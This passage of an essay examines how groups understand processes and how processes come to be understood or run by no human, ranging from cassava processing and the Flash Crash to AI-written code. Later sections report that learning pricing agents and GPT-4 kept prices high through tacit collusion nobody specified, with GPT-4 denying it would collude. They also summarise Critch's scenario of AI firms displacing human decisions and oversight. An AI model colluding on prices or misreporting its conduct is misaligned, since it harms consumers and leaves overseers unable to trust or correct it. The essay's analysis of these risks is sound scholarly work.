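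Something can follow from what people know without anyone having concluded it. Hayek used this point to criticise the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that rational calculation was possible without markets for the means of production. Schumpeter argued that consumers who value finished goods thereby also value whatever goes into making them. Hayek replied that they do not. The value of tin depends on how much tin there is as well as on how much people want solder, and the people who want solder usually know nothing about the mines. Perhaps Schumpeter meant only that consumers' valuations imply the value of tin, but Hayek objected that implication holds only among "propositions simultaneously present to one and the same mind".

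This is too strict as a statement about logic. Even if nobody has thought of both facts about the beans, together they imply that the company will run out, and the definition of distributed knowledge depends on that. Hayek's practical point still holds, because nobody can explain the coming shortage, or warn the shops about it, until one person knows both facts.

Prices can spare people some of that work. If the port closes, beans will become more expensive, and B may start using them sparingly even if no one at the company has drawn the conclusion. That may be all the customers need. But it doesn't enable anyone to say why the beans are short or what would happen if the port reopened next week, and the collective claim is about that ability.

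### When nobody has put the steps together

Suppose that each of the three employees now understands only their own step and adds a safety margin of 10%. For every 100 bags the shops expect to sell, C sends out 110, B roasts 121 so that C will not run short, and A buys enough beans for 133. All three can explain their own margin and what would happen without it, but as the storeroom fills up, nobody can say why the company has a third more coffee than it needs.

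The simplest form of the collective claim is false here, but a second form is true. Each step is understood by somebody, but nobody understands how the steps fit together. If *f* stands for the way they fit together, the second form is that ∀*s* ∃*h* U(*h*, *s*) and ∀*h* ¬U(*h*, *f*). This implies the individual claim if understanding the whole process requires understanding *f*.

Dividing the process differently does not solve the problem. Dividing it into smaller steps can give every half-understood step its experts, but it does not help with *f*. Each step becomes easier to understand, while more of the explanation lies in the connections between steps.

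The overfull storeroom is easy to explain, because the explanation follows from three numbers that the employees could tell one another. Gode and Sunder's result with random traders was harder, and they needed months to explain it even though they had already told each other everything they knew. Talking helps much less when people have already shared what they know but can't see what follows from it.

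Partial sharing may not be enough either. If A knew about B's margin in addition to her own, and B knew about C's, each would expect a surplus of 21%, and the actual surplus of 33% would puzzle them both. A price can pass from one end of a market to the other through Hayek's overlapping fields of vision without anyone seeing how several small effects multiply.

It seems more useful to say that the collective claim is true of the company until the three employees pool what they know at lunch, and false afterwards, than to say it was never true. A critic might object that they could have explained the surplus in the storeroom all along by pooling their knowledge. That is right if pooling includes everything people could in principle tell one another, but this definition leaves out the time before they actually talk, when the beans are going stale.

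### Knowing through other people

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics experiment whose results appeared in an article with 99 authors. According to William Bugg, one of the physicists, the team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places analysed the data, examining more than two million photographs and measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 in which a short-lived "charmed" particle appeared. One group of 40 people took about 60 person-years to analyse a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the analysis alone would have taken one person about 180 years.

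Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. The few people who drafted it knew the most about the data, but they did not understand everything either. The other authors corrected their draft, and the team met to argue about its methods of analysis.

Hardwig reduces this kind of dependence to a chain of five people:

- A knows that *m*.
- B knows that *n*.
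- C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m*, then *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n*, that C knows *o*, and that if *n* and *o*, then *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for *p*, so Hardwig asks whether anybody knows *p*. He sees two acceptable answers. One is that D and E know *p* "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. The other is that only the five together know it, in which case D may say "we know that *p*" but not "I know that *p*". Denying that *p* is known at all would mean denying that most cooperative research produces knowledge.

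Hardwig's chain is very different from the unspoken knowledge about the beans, because his five people have communicated and D has drawn the conclusion. But D has taken *m* and *n* on trust, and might be unable to say what would follow if A had made a mistake. So people can pool knowledge well enough to reach a correct conclusion without pooling their understanding of it. To share that understanding, D would have to be able to go back to A and B and get an explanation.

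### Whether a group can understand

Philosophers have written much more about whether groups can know things than about whether they can understand them, and Malfatti calls collective understanding partly unexplored. The simplest proposal is that a group understands something when most of its members do. Boyd (2021), in *Group Understanding*, argues against this with the example of two historians, one who thinks Rome fell because of barbarian invasions and one who blames government corruption. Boyd supposes that either cause would have been enough, so each historian understands part of the truth. Yet anyone who asked the pair for an explanation would come away confused, because the historians don't accept each other's reasons. If Boyd is right, people can each understand something and still fail to understand it as a group.

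The opposite possibility, a group that understands what no member does, faces a more serious difficulty. Most philosophers agree that understanding involves grasping how things are connected. Information can be split between places, with half of a phone number in one drawer and half in another. It's much less clear how people could split the work of grasping a connection. If one person has the cause in mind and another has the effect, neither seems to have grasped how one leads to the other. Boyd calls this the problem of distributed grasping.

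Boyd compares group understanding to physical grasping. A man falls into a fast river, and a friend on the bank throws him a rope but can't hold it alone. Three more people take hold, and together they pull him out. The group has a grip on the rope that none of them has individually. Boyd suggests that a group grasps an idea in a similar way if the idea and the reasons for it are represented somewhere in the group and the members rely on one another. They must recognise that they share a goal and couldn't reach it alone. If the first friend were strong enough to need no help, the grip would be his rather than the group's. In a large laboratory, members can rely on one another through smaller teams, so not everyone has to depend directly on everyone else.

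Boyd then compares two garages that employ equally good specialists. At one, the mechanics trust each other and pass each car along in a fixed order. At the other, they work haphazardly, hardly talk, and keep rechecking one another's work. A car comes in with an odd noise caused jointly by the brakes and the wheel alignment. Both garages could get rid of the noise, but Boyd thinks only the mechanics who talk to each other would find the cause and be able to explain it to the owner. He concludes that only their garage understands the noise.

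Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, think we don't need to suppose that groups themselves understand things. They discuss only whole scientific fields and leave open whether smaller groups, such as laboratories, can understand. They consider "the community understands hunger" an imprecise way of saying that at least one scientist understands hunger, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated that understanding in the way the field expects. They accept that astronomers understood planetary orbits in 1543, because Copernicus did and he published his theory, although most of his colleagues rejected it. On this view, a community can't understand anything that none of its members understands.

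The disagreement affects whether the collective claim is true. Suppose ten specialists can jointly answer any question about a supply chain, but the full explanation is too long for any of them to follow. Boyd could say that the group understands the supply chain. If we extended Khalifa and Goldberg's view to small groups, neither the group nor any of its members would understand it, so the collective claim would be true.

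Boyd argues that groups can have understanding as well as produce it. In his example, no single mechanic at a garage understands how to fix a whole car, so if that understanding has to belong to something, it must belong to the garage. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a sceptic can reply that each mechanic has a partial understanding and there is no whole understanding that has to belong to anything. In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière argues on other grounds that we should sometimes regard groups as agents that understand, and connects this to emergence, meaning that what a group does does not map straightforwardly onto what its members do.

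For economic processes, we may not have to decide whether a group literally grasps anything. We can ask a group, as well as a person, what a step does, why it works and what would change if someone altered it. In the garage, whoever explains the noise to the owner has to grasp how the brakes and the alignment interact, so at least one person has the understanding that the sceptic demands. The two sides disagree only about explanations too long for one person to grasp. Even then, specialists who can together reliably answer the three questions can predict the effects of a change and correct mistakes. It seems reasonable to call this pooled understanding.

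However, a group's success does not by itself show that the group understands what it is doing. In 1995 Hutchins described how the crew of the USS Palau brought the ship safely to anchor after a serious malfunction. Neither the captain nor the navigator could have done it alone, and some of the necessary thinking took place "both inside and outside the heads of the participants". Boyd, who quotes the passage, treats the crew's success as a reason to credit the crew itself with knowledge. But a market whose traders act at random also succeeds, and no one would credit those traders with understanding. Whether the crew collectively understood depends on whether they could have explained afterwards why their manoeuvres worked, and what they would have done if something else had broken.

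Alexander Bird has a more generous account of what communities know, which Povich sets out in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. Roughly, the scientific community knows something if it is true, is accessible to the relevant scientists, and comes from institutions that tend to filter out falsehoods and put the results to use. Bird imagines a Dr. N. who publishes a finding in a reputable journal and then dies, after which everybody forgets the finding. He holds that the community still knows it, since any scientist could look it up. Jennifer Lackey objects that the community is only in a position to know it.

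Povich defends Bird by imagining an automated system that picks out Dr. N.'s paper as reliable and passes it to another system, which recommends developing a drug. Somebody then clicks "approve". Povich holds that the community has acted on its knowledge, although no member is aware of the finding. Even if he is right about knowledge, the person who clicked still can't say why the drug should work. If nobody else can either, the community has knowledge in Bird's sense without understanding.

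Bird has since developed his view of science as social knowing in *Knowing science* (2022). In his view, social knowing depends on how a community is organised as well as on how much its members know. *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?* suggests that some specialist communities in philosophy ought to meet Bird's standard but do not yet seem to, unlike semiconductor physicists, his main example.

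### Keeping pooled understanding usable

The charm experiment shows what a group needs to keep understanding what it has done. The physicists reported 47 charm events, but only 37 passed all of their tests. A few years later, a rival laboratory might ask why the team discarded the other ten and whether looser tests would have changed the result. The team can answer if there are people to ask, records to consult, specialists whose expertise overlaps, and a way to check whom to trust. Each of these can fail even if everyone did good work at the time.

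The quickest way to get an answer is to ask whoever chose the tests, but that person may have retired or forgotten, or may work for a company that doesn't let her talk. Bird gives a similar example, a reclusive Dr. Q. who dies without publishing her results, so that what she knew is lost. The rivals, and perhaps most of the 99 authors, also don't know which author to ask.

Records last longer than people. In this case the team had its photographs, its measurements, and a published article of less than four pages. The article lists the tests the team used, but to work out what different tests would have changed, a reader also needs to know which alternatives the team rejected, and people often don't write that down. Business records also go out of date when the process changes, so a manual may describe how a warehouse worked before its last three reorganisations. Even a complete record is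 useful only while there are people with the training to read it. Dr. N.'s forgotten paper could restore what she understood only to a scientist who found it and could follow it.

Overlapping knowledge matters most where one person's work meets another's. Only experimentalists wrote the charm article. According to Bugg, none of them could have made the changes in theory that their results might require, most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Somebody therefore had to know enough about both sides of each boundary to notice when the two didn't fit. In Boyd's badly run garage, the brake specialist and the alignment specialist may each do their job well and never discover that the noise comes from both the brakes and the alignment. Overlap is also easy to lose, because on a budget it looks like duplication. If two people understand the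 same handover, a firm can save a salary by dismissing one, and may notice no difference until the handover goes wrong.

Hardwig thinks nobody can avoid trusting experts. A layperson usually can't assess an expert's reasons. To confirm that her doctor is incompetent, for example, she would generally have to know what doctors know. She can ask other doctors, but then she is relying on them. Hardwig thinks she should still usually defer to the experts, because her own judgement would be worse. He allows exceptions if she suspects that they are biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He concedes that when the experts disagree and she can't tell who is best, she has no rational way to choose between them.

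A chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence, and it can fail to do so without anyone lying. If two auditors each approve a company's accounts because the other has approved them, both have a reason for confidence, but neither has looked at the accounts. Similarly, ten experts who all rely on one original measurement offer much less reassurance than ten who each made their own. Hardwig notes that scientists rarely repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems wrong. He thinks fraud horrifies them partly because it reminds every researcher how much of her own work rests on results she hasn't checked and couldn't.

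The remedy can't be for everyone to check everything. The mechanics at Boyd's second garage try something like that, and their repairs take much longer than at the better garage, where mechanics assume that their colleagues know what they are doing. That assumption works as long as somebody would find out if the brake specialist became careless, but mutual reliance as Boyd defines it doesn't guarantee that anyone would. A garage has some protection, because a customer whose brakes still squeal will bring the car back. In a process whose mistakes take years to appear, the people who could have explained them may have left.

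## How a process comes to be understood by no human

A group can lose its understanding of a process when the members who understood it retire, but people also run processes that none of them has ever understood. Some of these are thousands of years old, and others involve software that learns its own rules or produces more output than anyone reads.

### Recipes that work before anyone can explain them

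Bitter cassava is a starchy root containing compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe to eat. They scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling the roots alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would leave some cyanide, which can cause goitre or nerve damage if eaten every day for years. A cook who skipped the two-day wait would save work and notice nothing wrong. If her family fell ill years later, she would have no particular reason to blame the cassava.

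Biochemists eventually explained why the cassava recipe works. Grating breaks open the plant's cells and brings a compound called linamarin into contact with an enzyme that breaks it down, releasing cyanide that then evaporates or washes away. Before that explanation, the collective claim was presumably true of cassava processing, because no human could say why grating and waiting removed the poison. The cooks could carry out every step, and they surely knew that badly prepared roots were dangerous. They may have understood more than outsiders assume, since tasting for bitterness can teach people a good deal about which roots need more work.

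Cooks may have arrived at such a recipe without anyone designing it, by copying whoever seemed to do well, so that small improvements accumulated over generations. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether something similar can happen in a laboratory. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each spoke. By moving the weights, the students tried to make the wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as quickly as possible. Two things affect its speed. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start.

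The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student then predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. Between the first and the last student in a chain, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres an hour, which shortened the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. The first students averaged 4.60 out of 10 on the prediction test, and the last averaged 4.47. The estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a small gain in understanding, of up to a quarter of a point from one student to the next.

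In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This did not noticeably speed up progress. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about the distance of the weights from the axle, 17 received one about the wheel's balance, and only 6 received one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories. Students whose theory covered only one of the two factors mostly experimented with that factor. They did better on the test questions about it and worse on the questions about the other factor.

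Two students who knew different halves of the theory could have pooled their understanding of the wheel by talking to each other. The experimenters already knew the physics, so the wheel was never a case of collective incomprehension. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people can improve a device by copying and adjusting it without understanding it any better. This makes it easier to believe that a whole society could improve its cassava processing in the same way, when no experimenter had the answer.

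Even the narrower conclusion is in dispute. François Osiurak and colleagues rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one, wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, and added a control group who had never used the wheel. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, reports that understanding did improve as the wheels got faster. Part of the disagreement may come from the original test, whose ten questions left little room to detect a modest improvement. Defenders of the original experiment reply that it was meant to show only that a technology can improve without its users understanding it better, not that reasoning is useless.

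A different criticism applies to both versions. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that the participants were literate people with a Western education in physics, working at a screen. Their situation was very different from learning to make a bow and poisoned arrows in a group that depends on them for food. This seems a serious problem for conclusions about early toolmakers, but a smaller one for conclusions about modern businesses. An employee who takes over a spreadsheet of settings that worked last year is in much the same position as the second student in a chain.

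### Events too fast to follow

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. During the Flash Crash, traders had to decide what to do without knowing what was happening. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission published their explanation on 30 September, almost five months later.

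*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* reports that at 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but soon tried to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

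This trading made the program sell faster. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts around more quickly and the volume doubled, the program would try to sell 9,000, although nobody new wanted to buy. Prices fell until 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because trading firms had withdrawn when prices moved sharply. Some of the remaining offers were placeholders at absurd prices that the firms had never expected anyone to accept.

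The selling program was simple enough to explain in a sentence, but on the day people did not understand how the program, the high-frequency traders and the safeguards affected one another. The second form of the collective claim was therefore true of the crash, as it was of the coffee company's overfull storeroom. Nobody could have followed the trades as they happened, but computers recorded them, so investigators could later go through them as slowly as they liked.

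Others soon disputed the explanation. CME Group, which ran the futures market, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the investor had sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, whom the official report had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intent to cancel them. Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016.

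Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, and thought the data fitted the regulators' original explanation. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in a paper with the same main title, reported that high-frequency traders had not changed how they traded when prices fell. That makes it harder to blame the crash on a sudden change in their trading, though they may still have made it worse.

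People disagree much less about who sold what than about what would have happened if the investor had sold more slowly or if Sarao had not traded that day, and nobody can repeat the afternoon with those changes to find out.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

Researchers can rerun a market if all the traders are programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues used such a market to test whether programs that learn from experience would keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

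Two firms sell similar products, each costing 1 to make. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells the following number of units, with the scale chosen for convenience:

*q*₁ = 100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives these results for three pairs of prices:

| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's sales | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
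|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.60 | 1.93 | 68 | 41 | 17 |

If both firms consider only the current period, they end up charging about 1.47. Together they would earn the most at about 1.93, the price a monopolist owning both would choose. But a firm that cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.60 earns 41 instead of 34, so high prices are likely to last only if each firm expects to lose more from its rival's response than it gains from the cut.

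Calvano and colleagues studied pricing programs that learn by a method called Q-learning. Each program has a table with a number for every combination of the two most recent prices and the price it could choose next. It usually chooses the price with the highest number, sometimes tries another at random, and adjusts the number according to the profit that follows. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. After long training, the programs usually charged well above the competitive price. They also developed a pattern of punishment and recovery that nobody had written into them. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and over the next several periods both prices climbed back.

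*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that some researchers doubted whether Q-learning mattered in practice, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models come already trained. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. They could see recent prices and their own sales and leave notes for themselves, but could communicate with each other only through prices. Nobody told them how demand worked or that the competitor was a program.

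All the copies had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. In 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. In the latest version of their paper, from August 2026, Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

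To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers edited the models' notes. They replaced a model's plans with a sentence warning against starting a price war, then restarted the market from that point. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences in favour of undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. These effects are small compared with the gap between a monopolist's price and cost, which is about 0.93. The researchers also erased the model's other notes each time. Still, the trials are good evidence that what a model writes about price wars affects the price it sets.

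People understand part of what language models do when they set prices. In one respect a model is easier to study than a human manager, because researchers can change its notes and run it again from the same point. But Fish and colleagues say it is still an open question what in the training leads the models to avoid price wars. They also found that harmless-looking phrases in a model's instructions could have a large effect on prices, which a merchant would have trouble predicting without running the market first. Asking the model may not help either. When they asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not.

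Their market had two firms and simple, stable demand, so it is uncertain how often this would happen in a real market. Even so, Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who warned in 2026 that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if "no one understands how its pricing technology actually works".

### Output that piles up faster than people can read it

AI can also produce work that any competent specialist could understand given time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The technology chief measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.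 By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the average active developer produced twice as many as in early 2025.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 at the beginning, there were about 310 by the end. Within those totals, the number with no human reviewer rose from 11 to roughly 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to roughly 65. People were reviewing more code than before, but AI was adding code much faster than human review was growing.

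The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although the measure would miss many defects and any code that had become harder to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable place for AI because it did not limit developers' spending on the tools.

None of these figures measures understanding. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, and a developer who supervised the AI may be able to explain every line. There may also have been accepted changes that nobody could explain. If so, the collective claim was true of those changes, but it might stop being true once somebody read the code. He et al. leave open how much a person needs to understand before a company releases code.

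Academic publishing may face a similar problem. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle, and expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers. This is an opinion piece, without measurements like those from the software company.

People sometimes understand a text they have not read, because they understand what it was copied from. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, and by 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked on the translation at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, and the translation was ready to merge after 11 days.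 A person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read the roughly one million lines the project added.

Sumner compared many parts of the translation with the original side by side, but he did not read all of it. Other copies of Claude searched each piece for errors, and a large set of automated tests checked whether the new version behaved like the old one. Sumner is not a neutral judge, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the translation since June, and Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of the tool.

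Sumner claims that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the mechanically translated Rust. If he is right, people could collectively understand the new code even though nobody has read all of it. His claim is plausible for most of the code. But he also lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

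In one of the 19 faults, a line of code was meant to update a list of files and check the result. The Zig program always did both, but the finished Rust version skipped the whole line and so did not update the list. A programmer who understood the original could have read the translated line and confidently predicted the wrong behaviour. Sumner's team has since explained and fixed all 19 faults, but others may remain. If AI had written Bun from scratch, there would have been no earlier version for anyone to understand.

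### Not yet explained, explained late, and perhaps beyond explanation

In Humphreys's terms, most of these processes were opaque at the time but not essentially opaque, and people have since explained some of them more fully than others.

| Process | Has anyone explained it? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava processing | Yes, long after people began doing it | Very little |
| The Flash Crash | Yes, after almost five months | Agreement on what would have prevented it |
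| Prices set by Q-learning programs | Largely, through experiments on the programs | A full account of why learning leads there |
| Prices set by language models | In part | What in their training makes them avoid price wars |
| Code without a human reviewer | Perhaps not yet | Somebody with time to read it |

Whether the Flash Crash was essentially opaque depends on how much time a person has. No human could have followed the trades as fast as they happened, so even the cleverest trader watching live could not have understood them. With the records and five months, she might have. The SEC was still able to act before the official explanation appeared. In June 2010, more than three months earlier, it approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares.

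Language models are the best candidates for processes beyond explanation. A model performs at least billions of multiplications to produce one price, more than anyone could check by hand in a lifetime. If all those multiplications are relevant elements, the model is essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to every human. But, as with weather simulations, people may not need to check every operation. Researchers might find a few patterns inside a model that explain why it keeps prices high and let them predict how it would respond to new instructions.

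They might also fail, perhaps because the price depends on so many small tendencies, picked up from so many documents, that no accurate explanation would be short enough to grasp. Demonstrating this would support the strong version of the collective claim, provided the explanation was also too long for specialists to divide among themselves. A few years without a full explanation is much weaker evidence, since people processed cassava to make it safe to eat for thousands of years before anyone could explain why the processing worked.

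### When the explanation comes from an AI

People who cannot explain a step may ask an AI to explain it. They can come to understand the step this way, because the source of an explanation does not matter if the explanation is correct and a person grasps it. Students learn from textbooks they could not have written. But an AI's ability to explain a step does not by itself disprove the claim that humans collectively do not understand the process, just as a manual that nobody has read would not disprove it.

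Suppose the coffee company asks a language model why its allocation program sends forty bags to one shop and twelve to another. The model answers that the first shop is near a university and term has just begun. The manager can infer that the shop's allocation should fall during the holidays, and test this by changing the dates. If she can work out several such consequences herself, and the program behaves as she expects, she has begun to understand the step. If she has to ask the model each time, she may have a reliable adviser, but she is like D in Hardwig's chain, who could not say what would follow if one of his sources had made a mistake.

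The model might also give her a plausible explanation that is false. Because of warnings in earlier studies, Fish and colleagues did not take their pricing models' written reasoning at face value, so they changed the notes and checked whether the prices changed too. The coffee company could run a similar test if it can rerun its program, but someone who asks an AI to explain a past crash can only compare the answer with the records.

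A true explanation can mislead if it leaves something out. The students who inherited half of a theory about the wheel did worse on questions about the other half, probably because they had stopped trying arrangements the theory did not cover. Likewise, once the manager knows about the term dates, she may stop looking for other causes and be less prepared than a more puzzled colleague for what the program does when a road closes.

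AI can also write explanations faster than people can read them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers already wrote about half of all review comments. An AI could summarise the code and the comments in a paragraph, and a developer could approve the change after reading only that. Whether she understood the change would depend on what she could predict from the paragraph. She could find out by writing down what she expected to happen if she removed a particular line, then removing it in a test copy.

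## How a process comes to run without humans

People usually leave a process gradually, losing some roles before others. A developer who approves AI-written code after reading only a summary may not understand it, but she still takes part in the process because the code can't proceed without her approval. If her company let an automated reviewer approve changes instead, she would lose that role even if she understood every line.

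### Four roles

People can do the work of a process, make its decisions, be the buyers it serves, or own the assets it uses. A baker who owns her shop and buys her own bread has all four roles. Owning does not count as taking part, and buying counts only if the process includes the sale, so the claim that humans are absent from a process can be true even when people own its assets and benefit from it.

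Since 2001, the Japanese company FANUC has run a factory where robots build other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. During those weeks, nobody works on the line or makes decisions about it. But other companies buy the robots, shareholders own the factory, and FANUC's engineers can presumably still explain every step, since they designed both the robots and the line.

Each role also comes in degrees. A manager might choose a supplier herself, approve the one a program recommends, or hear about the program's choice afterwards and have a day to object. She has some say in all three cases, but in the third she may be too busy to object.

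### A battery company without people

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. Alexander then removes these people one after another. He doesn't discuss how much people understand at each stage, so the last column of the table is an estimate.

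| Change | Role that humans lose | Does understanding go too? |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, replaces the inventor | Work | Possibly, although chemists could still take the battery apart |
| Robots replace the factory workers | Work | Not necessarily, as FANUC's line shows |
| A superintelligent program replaces the chief executive | Decisions | Probably, for any decision too complicated for a human to have made |
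| An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company | The owners' decisions, and perhaps ownership | Not necessarily, since the fund may follow a simple rule |
| The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between automated companies | Buying | Not necessarily, since an onlooker could see where the batteries go |

Each early replacement could be a good business decision. If the same thing happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that made goods for one another. Alexander calls such an economy "utterly pointless", even though it could build mines, railways and factories and show every sign of growth.

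It is unclear whether an economy could keep going without human customers. Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Whether they could keep each other in business depends on how much steel a robot yields. Suppose that building a robot takes two tonnes of steel and that the robot digs up enough ore for three tonnes before it wears out a year later. A hundred robots would then provide the steel for 150 the next year and 225 the year after. If each robot yielded only 1.9 tonnes, a hundred would provide for 95, and the loop would slowly shrink to nothing unless somebody supplied steel from outside. In 1949 the economists David Hawkins and Herbert Simon worked out a general version of this condition for many industries at once. A real loop would also need electricity, spare parts, land and many other inputs, and Alexander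 admits that he can't say whether a whole economy could close in this way. A loop as simple as his would be easy to understand even if few or no humans took part in it.

Alexander also mentions a real loop that arose by accident. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a book about fly genetics. By watching the prices, he worked out that one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first. Each program updated its price once a day, so both prices rose by about 27% daily. In ten days the higher price went from about $2.2 million to $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book at those prices, and nobody was making the decisions, but Eisen could explain the whole process from outside. The price then fell to about $106, apparently because one of the sellers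 had noticed.

Alexander gives two reasons why humans might not disappear completely. The first companies must have sold to humans, and later ones to companies that did, so unless a loop forms by accident, every company should exist to satisfy some human demand. Likewise, even if companies own other companies, the chain of owners should end with people. He is unsure of the second argument, asking "is this right?"

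He worries more about long chains. If there are a hundred companies between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each wants something slightly different from what the next one needs, the mine could end up doing something no customer would have asked for. As an invented example, if each company passes on 99% of what its customer wants, 37% of what the human customer wants reaches the mine after a hundred steps. At 95%, less than 1% does. The calculation assumes that the errors build up and that no company refuses a delivery, though customers normally do when they get the wrong thing.

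Alexander did not expect the future to look like this, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it. As an example of early progress towards automated ownership, he gave the DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum network and allocated money according to its members' votes. A few weeks after he published the essay, somebody exploited a flaw in the fund's code and drained about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to alter the network's records so that investors could recover their money. People had meant to let software run the fund, but they soon took back control when the software failed. The code was public and fairly short, which helped them find the flaw.

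### The production web

Alexander's company loses its people because each replacement is profitable. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) adds competition between companies, which makes it hard for any of them to stop replacing people. In his first story, technology companies develop software that recommends better business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Humans start to lose their role in decisions while most of them are still working.

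Highly automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and similar industries begin trading with one another because they can close deals faster than anyone else. They become a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, robots and programs replace nearly all the web's workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

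People lose understanding earlier and faster than in Alexander's essay. From the beginning, nobody can read the companies' objectives, which are large networks of numbers that training has tuned to produce profitable behaviour. Regulators can examine bank records at first, but they lose this paper trail when the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow. The board members keep their seats but can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely "appeasing" it.

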